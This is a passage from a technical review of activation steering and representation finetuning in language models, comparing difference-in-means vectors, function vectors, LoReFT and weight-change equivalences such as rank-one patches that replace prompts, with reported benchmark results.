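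Normalisation may be part of the explanation. Both models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. When m is very large, the rescaled vector is almost the same as a rescaled v, whatever the original activation was. Increasing m further then barely changes the input to later layers, so preference and utility would both level off even without a region of valid activations.

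The experiments also show that methods sharing this form can produce very different results. On the questionnaire, where guessing gives 50%, the difference-in-means vector reached 53% in Gemma and 55% in Qwen, while the vectors trained with the two standard objectives reached between 88% and 98%. On the AXBENCH concepts, scored from 0 to 2, Gemma got 0.50 without steering, 1.06 with difference-in-means, and 1.45 or 1.56 with the trained vectors, depending on the objective. LoRA got 1.52 or 1.65 with the same two objectives. A trained vector can therefore do nearly as well as a change to a whole matrix.

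### Does steering write where the model stores a variable?

A successful steering vector might change a variable that the model then uses, or it might change the answer in some other way. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task that can distinguish these two cases. They finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write the state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to keep track of it.

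At layer 12, they compared the mean activations for the two values of this bit and found a 16-dimensional subspace, which they call a register, that carries it. To flip the bit, they added the difference between the two means, restricted to the register, and left the written text unchanged. In the version of the task they later used for steering, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random subspaces. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state for the model to compute with and not just an answer.

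They compared this with a steering method called function vectors. A function vector is built from the average outputs of a few attention heads, chosen because those outputs make the desired answer more likely. This one combined five heads and worked best when added at eight times its original size. It produced the intended next state on 64.3% of held-out examples, not far below the register edit. But only 5.7% to 13.4% of its squared length lay in the register.

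The function vector overlaps with the register at least a dozen times more than chance, since a random vector in the full 3,584-dimensional space would have about 0.4% of its energy in any given 16 dimensions. The function vector was 2.19 times as long as the register edit, and the cosine of the angle between the two was typically 0.254. Multiplying these gives 0.56, so the function vector moves the activation roughly half as far in the register edit's direction as the register edit does. The function vector's component in the register could therefore be responsible for some of its success. Steering with that component removed would test this. Shih and colleagues conclude only that the function vector isn't a direct write to this register, and they allow that later layers may turn it into one.

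The register edit is also a difference of means, so difference-in-means itself did not cause the failure here. Unlike ordinary steering, the register edit depends on the current state and stays within a subspace known to carry the variable.

Shih and colleagues' second experiment is harder to reconcile with the regression reading. It used two models without any special training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten solved examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. The experimenters hid the task by shuffling the answers among the examples, then tried to restore the right answer by editing the activation at the last token. They scored each edit relative to replacing that activation, at the chosen layer and all later layers, with the one from the unshuffled prompt. This replacement always made the model prefer the right answer.

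| Edit at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| replace with the activation from the unshuffled prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| function vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| function vector shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The edit in the first row reproduces the target activation exactly, so it has zero squared error at the edited layer, but it achieves nothing. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change, and their squared error was far larger than with no edit. At these sites, then, steering doesn't work by bringing activations closer to their natural targets.

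The vector's direction still mattered, though less in Qwen than in Llama. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little or no positive effect. In Qwen, a function vector for a different task scored 0.665, higher than the vector for the correct task. These results come from single tasks and layers chosen because steering worked well there, so they are examples of successful steering and may not be typical.

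Shih and colleagues also added a function vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. So the effect depends on the vector staying in the residual stream through most of the remaining layers. The model doesn't quickly copy the vector's content into another form that it can use instead.

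### Compared with prompting and finetuning

Prompting is the simplest way to change a model's behaviour, and on most benchmarks it still works better than difference-in-means. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. A language model scored each response on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of these three scores.

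| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| full finetuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| difference-in-means | 0.239 |

At the same time, difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting a concept. The projection of activations onto v distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it about as well as any other method did. Adding a direction that distinguishes two classes evidently does not always make the later layers respond to that difference.

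Better ways of choosing the vector have narrowed the gap with prompting. On the larger Gemma model, at the same layer, Heyman and Vandeputte raised the score of a single constant vector from 0.322 to 0.903 by fitting it to target activations from prompted runs. They reached 1.120, slightly above prompting at 1.075, by editing all layers with strengths that varied by token. Fitting the constant vector helped much less on the smaller model, where it scored only 0.311.

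The results of steering also depend heavily on how specific the goal is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests goals at three levels, from a general attitude such as enthusiasm to an exact expression such as the word "hooray". In Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 4, difference-in-means averaged about 3.0 on the general goals, the same as prompting. On exact expressions it scored 0.09, while prompting still scored 3.1. We might expect this from a memory with one key, because it adds the same vector at every token, not just where a particular word belongs. But a trained constant vector scored 1.9 on the exact expressions, so the constant form explains only part of the failure.

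*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, also favours prompting. It tested 23 methods on the two Gemma models and counted side effects on language quality, general abilities and safety. Some steering methods expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of those had more side effects overall. Vectors computed without training, such as difference-in-means, generally had a worse balance between concept strength and side effects than trained ones, but they can need very little data. Difference-in-means kept a fairly large share of its full effect with only a few examples.

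## Rewriting an activation change as a weight change

A steering vector leaves the weights alone, but we can ask which weight change would have had the same effect. Suppose a weight matrix W receives the input h, and we want its output to shift by d. The rank-one change

ΔW = dhᵀ / ‖h‖²

always does this, because hᵀh = ‖h‖² and so ΔW·h = d. The only condition is that h isn't zero. This is a DeltaNet overwrite with h as the key and Wh + d as the target.

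This identity holds for any shift, including random noise. That weakens the argument, which several papers base on this identity or a similar one, that prompting, steering and finetuning are closely connected. The identity also takes its regression target from the finished edit, so calling the edit a regression update adds no information.

For example, suppose a matrix with one output receives h = (3, 4) and the desired shift is 5. The formula gives ΔW = (0.6, 0.8), which raises the output for h by 5. The same ΔW leaves the output for (4, −3) unchanged and lowers the output for (−3, −4) by 5, whereas a steering vector would add 5 in all three cases. A constant shift fits more naturally in the bias, where Xu and colleagues put it. A weight change can produce a constant shift only if every input has the same nonzero component along some direction.

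Checking a few more inputs does little to test the claim. If the inputs are linearly independent, some matrix gives each of them any shift we choose, so a match is guaranteed. The test is more meaningful when one fixed weight change has to work for more inputs than the matrix has columns, or for inputs not used to compute it.

### Prompts as weight changes

A prompt changes what a model does without changing its weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, work out which weight change would replace it. Within one layer, the prompt can affect the current token's MLP only through the output of attention. Let a be that output without the prompt and a′ the output with it, and let W be the first matrix of the MLP. The patched matrix W + M has to do to a what W does to a′:

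(W + M)a = Wa′

Many matrices M satisfy this. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

M = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

which is the rank-one identity with the shift W(a′ − a). The rest of the MLP then receives exactly what it would have received with the prompt. The attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so a second patch adds a′ − a to the bias at the end of the MLP. That patch acts as a steering vector for this one token. Patching each layer in turn reproduces the effect of the prompt on the whole network.

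As a regression step, the first patch has key a, target Wa′ and prediction error W(a′ − a). The target comes from outside the edit, unlike in the bare identity, but getting it requires running the model with the prompt. The patch is exact only for the token that produced a.

Dherin and colleagues also describe the prompt as a learning process. Each additional prompt token changes the patch a little, and they write each change as a gradient step on a loss that is linear in W. They acknowledge that any sequence of changes can take this form. To connect it with ordinary regression, they construct a linear-attention layer by hand. Its prompt consists of examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and its weights contain an initial guess ω for the rule that links them. With suitable keys and values, its output for a new x is

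(ω − η × sum of (ωxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ) x

which is exactly the prediction after one gradient step on the squared error of all the examples. This proves that such a layer *can* do regression on its prompt. It doesn't prove that trained language models do.

Their first experiment checked the patches in a ten-layer transformer trained to infer linear functions from examples. The outputs with the prompt and with the patches agreed to about one part in a million. Since the equivalence is exact, only rounding or a programming mistake could have made them differ. A second, more informative experiment compared the patches in a one-layer transformer with ordinary finetuning of the same matrix on the same examples. Both reduced the test error in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions, which the algebra doesn't guarantee.

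In a third experiment they replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that reads tokens one by one into a fixed-size state. With attention, the patch changed less with each further example, but with the recurrent network it never converged. The identity holds for any layer that mixes information between tokens, including both of these, so it can't explain why transformers are better at learning from a prompt.

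### Extending the identity to modern models

The first derivation assumed a simplified transformer. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to any token position, any layer and the usual placement of normalisation before the MLP. In the general formula, a and a′ become the full MLP inputs without and with the prompt, respectively, and each token position needs its own patch.

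Many current models have no bias at the end of the MLP, so the second patch can't be applied there. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) apply it to other parameters. In Llama and Falcon it becomes a rank-one change to the last MLP matrix, and in Gemma it becomes a change to a vector that rescales the MLP's output entry by entry. They also prove that some prompts have no patch if a layer normalises the MLP's output to a fixed length without a trainable rescaling, though they know of no real model built that way.

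The patches were tested on Gemma 3 and Falcon by generating text from a prompt such as a request for a Martian weather forecast. With 32-bit numbers, the patched Gemma without the prompt always chose the same token as the original Gemma with the prompt. With a common 16-bit format, agreement fell to 87.5%, because the rescaling patch divides by numbers that can be close to zero. With a more stable formula, agreement returned to 100%.

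These results don't amount to storing a prompt in the weights, because Goldwaser and colleagues recomputed every patch for each new token, after running the original model on the whole text so far. They also point out that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and that the equivalence doesn't show that the model runs this kind of learning algorithm.

A similar identity lets us rewrite a prompt as steering. Extra prompt tokens change both the values that an attention head averages and the weights in that average. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that adding a single vector r to some of the existing tokens can have the same effect as adding the prompt. One part of r corrects the average value. Another part, which the value matrix maps to zero, corrects the total attention those tokens get. The proof holds the query fixed, and r depends on that query, so a different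 query will generally need a different vector.

### One patch for many inputs

To replace a prompt for good, a single patch has to work for every token. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for the best one by least squares. They run the model on a set of examples with and without an instruction, and record the attention output aᵢ without it and the shift δᵢ that the instruction causes. The best constant vector is the mean of the δᵢ, which is difference-in-means again. The best matrix change is

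(sum of Wδᵢaᵢᵀ) × (sum of aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

This is the standard regression solution, with the aᵢ as keys and the Wδᵢ as the desired output changes. In practice they penalize the size of the change, patch one layer after another, and can take partial steps over several batches of examples.

Unlike the single-token patches, this is not guaranteed to work. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 1B with the instruction in the prompt and with the patch in place of the instruction.

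| Task | Prompt | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| add or multiply a list of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| look up an invented dictionary with 8 entries | 100% | 99% |
| look up an invented dictionary with 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

For arithmetic, ten examples were enough to match the prompt. For rewriting toxic sentences, the patch reduced measured toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, slightly lower than the prompt's 6.7%, but the rewritten sentences were less similar in meaning to the reference answers.

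Limited matrix capacity can't explain the poor result on capitals, because the model already knew most of them and the patch only had to make it name them. Thirty-two dictionary entries are also very few for matrices of this size. On the dictionaries, accuracy dropped considerably when the question was worded differently from those used to compute the patch. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A linear memory would have the same problem, since new wording produces new keys.

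Dherin and colleagues had tried a fixed patch on their one-layer model, fitting it to between 1 and 100 queries and testing it on 100 others. As the number of fitting queries grew, the patched model's outputs on the test queries approached those produced with the full prompt. This test was much easier because each query was a list of only two numbers.

### Finetuning as an activation shift

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* asks whether steering could shift activations in the same way as finetuning does. It considers the type of MLP in most current models, which has three matrices:

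MLP(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h

Here φ is a simple nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If finetuning changes all three matrices slightly, the output shifts by approximately

(ΔW_d)m + W_d[p ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + s ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

where s = φ(W_g h) and p = φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h. If steering instead adds a small vector δ to the MLP's input, the output shifts by approximately

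W_d[p ⊙ (W_g δ) + s ⊙ (W_u δ)]

The bracketed parts have the same structure, and they agree if W_g δ matches ΔW_g h and W_u δ matches ΔW_u h. The steering formula has no counterpart to (ΔW_d)m. That term appears in model editing, where ROME and MEMIT change W_d and use m as the key.

For a single input, some δ before the MLP will usually produce the right shift despite the missing term. Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, a blog post on the same project, argue that steering there can't reach output directions outside the column space of W_d. But W_d normally has several times more columns than rows, so its column space usually includes every output direction. The required δ may still be too large for the approximation to hold, and it varies from input to input in a complicated way that a simple edit is unlikely to reproduce.

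Steering after the MLP avoids the problem because one can add the finetuned output minus the original output directly. This is exact for one input at a time, but it omits finetuning's changes to attention, which reach the end of the layer through the residual stream. In a Llama model, the norm of the MLP's output was only about 40% to 70% of the norm of the layer's total output. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* therefore edits the total output, after the MLP's output has been added to the residual stream.

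Adding a constant vector just before that sum has the same result as adding it just after. The site matters when the edit is a function of the activation, because the function receives the MLP's output before the sum and the whole stream after it. In the extreme case where W_d is zero, the MLP's output is always zero, so a function of it can only return a constant, while a function of the whole stream can still respond to the text.

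### What each can do alone

Even at the better site, steering and finetuning can't always replace each other. A layer's output is x + WF(x), where x is the residual stream and F(x) is the vector that enters the MLP's last matrix, W. Finetuning W changes only the second term, while a linear edit after the layer multiplies the whole sum by a matrix and so changes both terms.

Suppose the stream is a single number, W = 1, and F returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The layer then returns 2x for positive inputs and x for negative ones. Finetuning W can change the slope only for positive inputs. The linear edit can change both slopes but must keep their ratio at two to one. Neither edit alone can give 3x for positive inputs and 2x for negative ones, but setting W to one half and doubling the sum does. This comparison keeps F fixed. Full finetuning has more freedom because it can also change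 F.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* also trained both kinds of edit at once. Without constraints, the weight changes and the activation edits shifted activations in much the same directions, so they largely duplicated each other. Forcing them into perpendicular directions often helped, but the gains were mostly small. On one test, LoRA alone with a similar number of parameters still did better, at 64.3% against 59.3%.

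### How closely trained edits match finetuning

The main experiment trained a low-rank linear edit after every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On average over six reasoning benchmarks, the edits came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full finetuning while training about 0.04% as many parameters. The abstract of the conference version of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives a wider range, 0.4% to 1.5%. The edits clearly beat ReFT at the same size. They also beat LoRA on the two smallest models, but on Qwen 3 4B, LoRA scored 0.8 points above full finetuning and the edits scored 0.9 points below it.

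These edits depend on the activation, so they are closer to representation finetuning than to a steering vector. A variant that trained one constant vector per layer fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short of full finetuning. Some of the small gaps mean little. For example, the fully finetuned Gemma scored only 51.4% on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50%.

Similar accuracy also doesn't imply similar activations. Adila and Cooper computed the exact shift between an original and a finetuned model, then replaced it with the best linear function of the activation. Applying the exact shift reproduced the finetuned model's output exactly. Applying the linear fit gave output probabilities about as far from the finetuned model's as ReFT's were, and often slightly further. So linear edits trained on the task can score nearly as well as finetuning, even though a linear function reproduces finetuning's shifts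 rather poorly.

Other work converts a finished weight change into steering. *First-Order Steering* (2026) starts from LoRA adapters, calculates how each layer's output begins to change as an adapter's strength rises from zero, and averages this over a sample of activations. The average works well as a steering vector if the output changes almost linearly with strength and the shift is similar for different inputs. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) replaces weight updates with output shifts shared by all token positions, and reports nearly the same accuracy, even though a weight update generally shifts every token differently.

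A steering shift is easy to rewrite as a weight change if it is a linear function Bh of the activation h. The next matrix W computes W(h + Bh) = (W + WB)h, so adding WB to W has the same effect as steering. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) uses this to express a trained form of steering as a LoRA-style update, assuming the steering is locally linear. If B differs between regions of activations, no single weight change reproduces the steering in all of them.

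### Low-rank changes inside attention

Attention has four weight matrices, which produce queries, keys, values and the final output. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* studies the effect of a rank-one LoRA change abᵀ to one of these matrices in a model with linear attention.

Changing the value matrix adds a multiple of a to each token's value. The layer takes a weighted sum of these values, so the sum also shifts by a multiple of a, which the output matrix turns into a multiple of one fixed vector. Changing the output matrix shifts the layer's output by a multiple of a directly. In each case, all the shifts lie along one line, regardless of the text.

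A change to the query matrix adds a multiple of a to the query. The result therefore moves by a multiple of

(sum of vⱼkⱼᵀ) a

This shift is what linear attention's memory matrix returns for the query a, so its direction depends on what is stored from the context. If one text pairs the key (1, 0) with the value (1, 0) and another pairs the same key with the value (0, 1), the same change with a = (1, 0) shifts the two results in perpendicular directions. Changing the key matrix also produces shifts whose direction depends on the context.

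The experiments confirmed that changes to the value and output matrices produce shifts of exactly rank one, as the algebra requires. Query and key changes had to be larger to affect behaviour about as much, and their shifts were less concentrated in one direction. When training could change all four matrices, the query and key changes contributed meaningfully, and their effects didn't simply add to those of the value and output changes.

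Even a value change only approximates a steering vector, because the size of the shift depends on the context and its sign can flip. It resembles steering with a strength that varies by token, which Heyman and Vandeputte found works better than a constant strength. The argument for values also holds in an ordinary attention head with softmax, since changing the values doesn't affect that head's attention weights. *MetaSteer* (2026) deliberately uses the context-dependent part. It trains low-rank changes to all four matrices in every layer, so that fixed weights can change attention differently in different contexts.

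### Which equivalences could have failed

| Equivalence | Status | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| an output shift and a rank-one weight change | identity | one input |
| a prompt and a patch to each MLP | identity | one token after one particular text |
| a prompt and a shift to existing tokens | identity | one query |
| a rank-one value or output change and a shift along a fixed line | identity | all contexts, but the size varies |
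| finetuning an MLP and shifting its input | first-order approximation, with one term missing | small changes |
| a prompt and one fixed patch | least-squares approximation | good for arithmetic, poor for capitals |
| finetuning and trained edits after each layer | similar test scores | the models and benchmarks tested |

An experiment on any of the four identities can check the code and the rounding, but it can't support a theory of how models work. The last two equivalences could have failed, and partly did. Of the two, the fixed patch supports the regression view better, because its keys and targets come from outside the edit and a single matrix must fit many inputs. Trained edits after each layer are regression steps only in a looser sense, because they are trained on correct answers, not target activations.

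## Setting a coordinate instead of pushing it: LoReFT and related edits

A steering vector adds the same amount to every activation, regardless of what the activation contains. Some other edits read the activation's value along a chosen direction and add only the difference between that value and a target. LoReFT, the best known of these, follows the delta rule, with the activation itself as the memory.

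### The formula

For an activation h, *ReFT* defines LoReFT as

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is a matrix with r rows, each a direction in activation space. The rows have length one and are at right angles to each other, so Rh is a list of r coordinates of the activation h. Wh + b is a list of r target values for these coordinates, where W is a second matrix and b is a constant vector. The bracket is the difference between the target and current coordinates, and Rᵀ converts it into a vector the size of the activation. The edit doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to the rows of R. An activation in LLaMA-7B has 4,096 entries, and *ReFT* advises starting with r below 32.

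The formula comes from a method for finding out what activations represent. In a distributed interchange intervention, researchers run a model on a base input and a source input, and replace some coordinates of the base activation with those of the source:

h_base + Rᵀ(Rh_source − Rh_base)

Suppose we set some coordinates to target values measured in a run on another input. If the output then changes as it should when one particular fact about the input changes, those coordinates probably carry that fact. LoReFT has no other input to measure, so it learns a function that supplies the target values.

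### A full gradient step on the activation

Write t for the target Wh + b and hold it fixed. For any candidate activation x, half the squared error in the chosen coordinates is

½‖Rx − t‖²

and its gradient with respect to x is Rᵀ(Rx − t). A gradient step of size one from x = h gives h + Rᵀ(t − Rh), which is LoReFT. Multiplying the result by R shows that the new coordinates equal t exactly, because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. So LoReFT overwrites r coordinates in a single step.

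With one direction u, the update is

h ← h + (t − u·h)u

This is the delta rule for a memory with one output. The activation takes the place of the memory's weights, u is the key and t is the value. With several directions, LoReFT writes several key-value pairs at once, and they don't interfere because their keys are at right angles.

For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 3), so the current reading u·h is 3. To set it to 5, the edit adds 2u and gives (2.2, 4.6). To set it to 0, the edit subtracts 3u and gives (−0.8, 0.6). Setting a reading to zero is the same as projecting out the direction, a common way to remove a concept from an activation. *ReFT* lists this kind of projection as a special case of LoReFT.

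The derivation assumes a fixed target, but LoReFT computes the target from h. If we let the target vary with x, the gradient becomes (R − W)ᵀ(Rx − Wx − b), and a gradient step gives a different edit. DeltaNet doesn't have this complication because its values come from the token, not from the memory it is updating.

### Writing twice

An operation is idempotent if doing it a second time changes nothing. We can write the overwrite as

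h′ = (I − RᵀR)h + Rᵀt

where the first term erases the old coordinates and the second writes the new ones. A second overwrite with the same t erases exactly what the first one wrote and writes it again. In the example, setting the reading to 5 twice leaves it at 5. Adding 2u twice raises it from 3 to 7, because a push never looks at the current reading.

LoReFT as a whole is usually not idempotent, since a second application computes a new target from the edited activation. For example, with R = (1, 0), W = (0.5, 1) and b = 1, LoReFT takes (2, 1) to (3, 1), and a second application gives (3.5, 1). With the same R but W = (0, 1) and b = 2, both applications give (3, 1). The edit is idempotent if the target is constant or depends only on parts of the activation that the edit doesn't change.

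### Does the erasing matter?

The freedom in W also weakens the claim that LoReFT is a regression step. Any edit of the form h + Rᵀ(Ah + b) is a LoReFT edit with W = A + R. A plain steering vector is the case W = R, where the target is the current reading plus a constant. Setting a coordinate therefore differs from pushing it only when something restricts the target, for example to a constant.

*ReFT* tested both situations on four sets of arithmetic problems. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

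| Edit | Formula | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| add a constant | h + Rᵀb | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| set coordinates to constants | h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| add a linear function of h | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| LoReFT | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | 42.6 | 49.6 |

Erasing the old coordinates helped a lot with a constant. It made no clear difference with a trained W, which we should expect because the last two formulas describe the same set of edits.

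The two constant edits have the same number of parameters, but the comparison between them is still somewhat uneven. One adds Rᵀb, which is a single vector however many rows R has. The other sets coordinates and so also learns which r directions to erase, which lets training change more of what the edit does. All four edits also used settings tuned for LoReFT.

DiReFT, a simpler variant of LoReFT, drops the subtraction and the requirement that the directions be at right angles. It scored slightly below LoReFT in *ReFT*. *PreFT* (2026) trained both methods on a large set of instructions with Llama-3.2-1B, and DiReFT had slightly lower loss at every rank from 1 to 16 (0.809 against 0.812 at rank 16). The explicit subtraction evidently isn't essential when the rest of the edit can learn the same effect.

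### Targets measured from data

Parameterized steering uses a constant target that somebody has measured. Ogasawara and colleagues introduced it as a way to "set" activations where ordinary steering "pushes" them, in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). They take the mean activation p of examples with a trait and the mean n of examples without it, and let u be the direction from n to p. For a strength α, the edit is

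h ← h + (u·m − u·h)u, with m = ½(1 + α)p + ½(1 − α)n

This is LoReFT with one direction, W = 0 and b = u·m. At α = 1, the edit gives every activation the mean reading of examples with the trait, and at α = −1, the mean reading of examples without it. If those readings are 5 and 1, α = 0 sets the reading to 3. The regression claim is stronger here than for LoReFT because the key and the value both exist before the edit. Ogasawara and colleagues also note that the edit is idempotent.

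Their main tests used Llama 2 7B Chat on questions with two possible answers, and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the trait. On single traits, setting and pushing changed this preference by similar amounts, though pushing had the wider range for a few traits. This is expected if most activations start with similar readings, since the two edits then add nearly the same amount. They see an advantage in setting because α has a clear meaning, which is where the activation ends up.

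Controlling where the activation ends up still doesn't directly control how the model behaves. When they pushed along the direction for power-seeking, the preference stopped falling at a strength of about −0.6 and peaked at about 0.5. For both methods, they therefore look for the range of α over which the preference rises steadily, and rescale α so that this range runs from −1 to 1.

An overwrite can also be limited to the tokens that seem to need it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to distinguish activations from honest and dishonest responses. The classifier supplies the direction u and a threshold. When a token's reading falls below the threshold, one of the paper's methods sets the reading to a value typical of honest responses. It leaves other tokens unchanged.

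Another of their methods moves a reading below the threshold c to its mirror image above it. It adds 2α(c − u·h)u, which is a delta-rule step with target c and step size 2α. At α = 1 the step size is 2, so the error changes sign and keeps its magnitude. A second application would then undo the first, but the threshold test prevents this by leaving tokens already on the honest side unchanged.

Herbster and colleagues compared both methods with a constant push on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B, after a system prompt told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. All three methods restored much of the honesty or compassion. On Llama, honesty scores at the best settings ranged from about 62 to 77 out of 100. The constant push lowered scores on tests of general ability the most and caused the most repetition in long conversations.

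Setting the reading also damaged general ability in one case, honesty on Llama. Ordinary text there often had readings near or below the threshold, so the method overwrote activations that needed no correction. Mirroring did less harm, probably because it barely moves a token just below the threshold. These tests compare a selective edit with one that applies everywhere, so the benefit may come from leaving most tokens alone rather than from the overwriting.

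### A small memory that doesn't last

Treating the activation as the memory makes the algebra exact, but an activation is a much more limited memory than a weight matrix. A matrix returns a whole vector for each key, while an activation returns one number for each direction. An activation can hold at most d independent numbers, and the model already uses those directions for its own computation.

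The content also doesn't accumulate from one input to the next, because the model recomputes the activation for every token. So the theory of many successive writes, which was useful for ten thousand edits to a weight matrix, doesn't apply to separate conversations that use the same LoReFT edit.

LoReFT takes one step only when it is applied. Its training adjusts R, W and b by ordinary gradient descent to make the correct answers more probable, and does not use squared error at the edited layer. For the commonsense reasoning tests, training made six passes through about 170,000 examples. ROME also needs a gradient search, but only to find the value.

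The number of coordinates an edit sets also doesn't measure how much behaviour it can control. *ReFT* trained an edit that set one coordinate to a constant at the last token of a prompt, in one layer. The edit had 4,097 parameters in LLaMA-7B, and it made the model recite up to 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without a mistake. It could make the model recite at most 128 random tokens, so the model's memory of the book probably helped. The same kind of edit also trained the models to answer each of up to 256 numbered prompts with a different random token.

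After this edit, however, the coordinate has the same value for all 256 prompts. The information that distinguishes the prompts must lie in the rest of the activation and in earlier tokens, and the later layers must use it to produce the right answer. These experiments measure what the whole network can do with a well-chosen disturbance, which can be far more than the edited coordinate stores.

### LoReFT's results, then and since

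LoReFT, introduced in 2024, outperformed LoRA on several kinds of task while training far fewer parameters (0.031% of LLaMA-7B's, compared with LoRA's 0.83%).

| Task | Model | LoReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| commonsense reasoning | LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 74.7 |
| commonsense reasoning | Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 |
| following instructions | Llama-2 7B | 85.6 | 81.5 |
| language understanding | RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 88.1 |
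| arithmetic | LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 46.9 |
| arithmetic | LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 51.1 |

The LoRA scores came from earlier publications. LoReFT trained for longer than LoRA, but its commonsense score on LLaMA-7B fell only to 79.5 when it trained for the same number of passes.

Arithmetic was the exception. *ReFT* suggests that an edit to the prompt loses influence as the model writes a long solution, but later work also found problems near the beginning. In *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a model with a ReFT edit began the solutions to 100 school mathematics problems, and the original model finished them. The original model did slightly worse with these openings than on its own, and its results got worse as the openings got longer. *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning* (2025) attributes the poor results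 to editing a fixed choice of tokens, whose effect on the answer is uncertain, and instead looks for the activations that matter most to the reasoning.

More recent comparisons are mixed. Among the methods Wu and colleagues tested for making Gemma 2 express a concept, only prompting did better than LoReFT, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still treats LoReFT as a competitive baseline there. But in *PreFT*, LoRA reached a lower loss at rank 1 (0.805) than LoReFT did at rank 128 (0.808). A higher rank doesn't reliably help ReFT on other tasks. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), raising ReFT's rank from 1 to 4 improved its average accuracy over ten tasks in one of four comparisons and lowered it in the other three, once by nearly 18 points.

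### A transformer that overwrites its own stream

LoReFT adds overwrites to a finished model. *Deep Delta Learning* instead trains a model from the start with a delta-rule write in every attention and MLP part. Instead of adding its output to the residual stream x, each part makes the update

x ← x + β(v − k·x)k

The direction k is the part's usual output, rescaled to length one. Small extra branches compute the target v, a number between 0 and 4, and the gate β, a number between 0 and 2.

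*Deep Delta Learning* derives this update as a gradient step on ½(k·x − v)², with k and v held fixed and the gate β as the step size. A step size of 1 replaces the reading k·x with v, as in DeltaNet, and every gate starts training near 1. Unlike LoReFT's fixed directions, k changes with every token.

The experiments trained models the size of GPT-2 small on 49 billion tokens of educational web text. To isolate the effect of erasing, one variant omitted the term −k·x and kept everything else the same. Another variant used a wider stream that stores four numbers per coordinate.

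| Update | Validation loss | Average accuracy on eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary addition | 2.8543 | 48.56% |
| delta rule | 2.8482 | 48.73% |
| delta rule without erasing | 2.8608 | 47.37% |
| delta rule, wider stream | 2.8329 | 49.29% |
| wider stream without erasing | 2.8406 | 47.20% |

Within this design, erasing lowered the loss by 0.0126 with the normal stream. The gain over an ordinary transformer was about half that, 0.0061, and it shrank to 0.0014 in a model nearly three times the size. Each figure comes from a single training run, so we can't tell how much of these small differences is due to chance. The delta rule also made training about 12% slower. With the wider stream, nearly two thirds of the improvement in loss remained without erasing.

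The version without erasing is also not a fair stand-in for ordinary addition. An ordinary layer controls the length of the vector it adds, whereas this version discards the length of the output and can write at most 8 units along k. Half of the gates in one such model averaged above 1.5, which suggests that the layers would have written more without these limits. Some of the 0.0126 may therefore be due to the limits.

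An ordinary layer can also learn to correct the stream without a built-in comparison, because it receives the stream as input and can estimate what is there and output the difference. Elhage and colleagues found hints of neurons that remove information, which is consistent with this. Such learned corrections would explain why building in the comparison gains so little.

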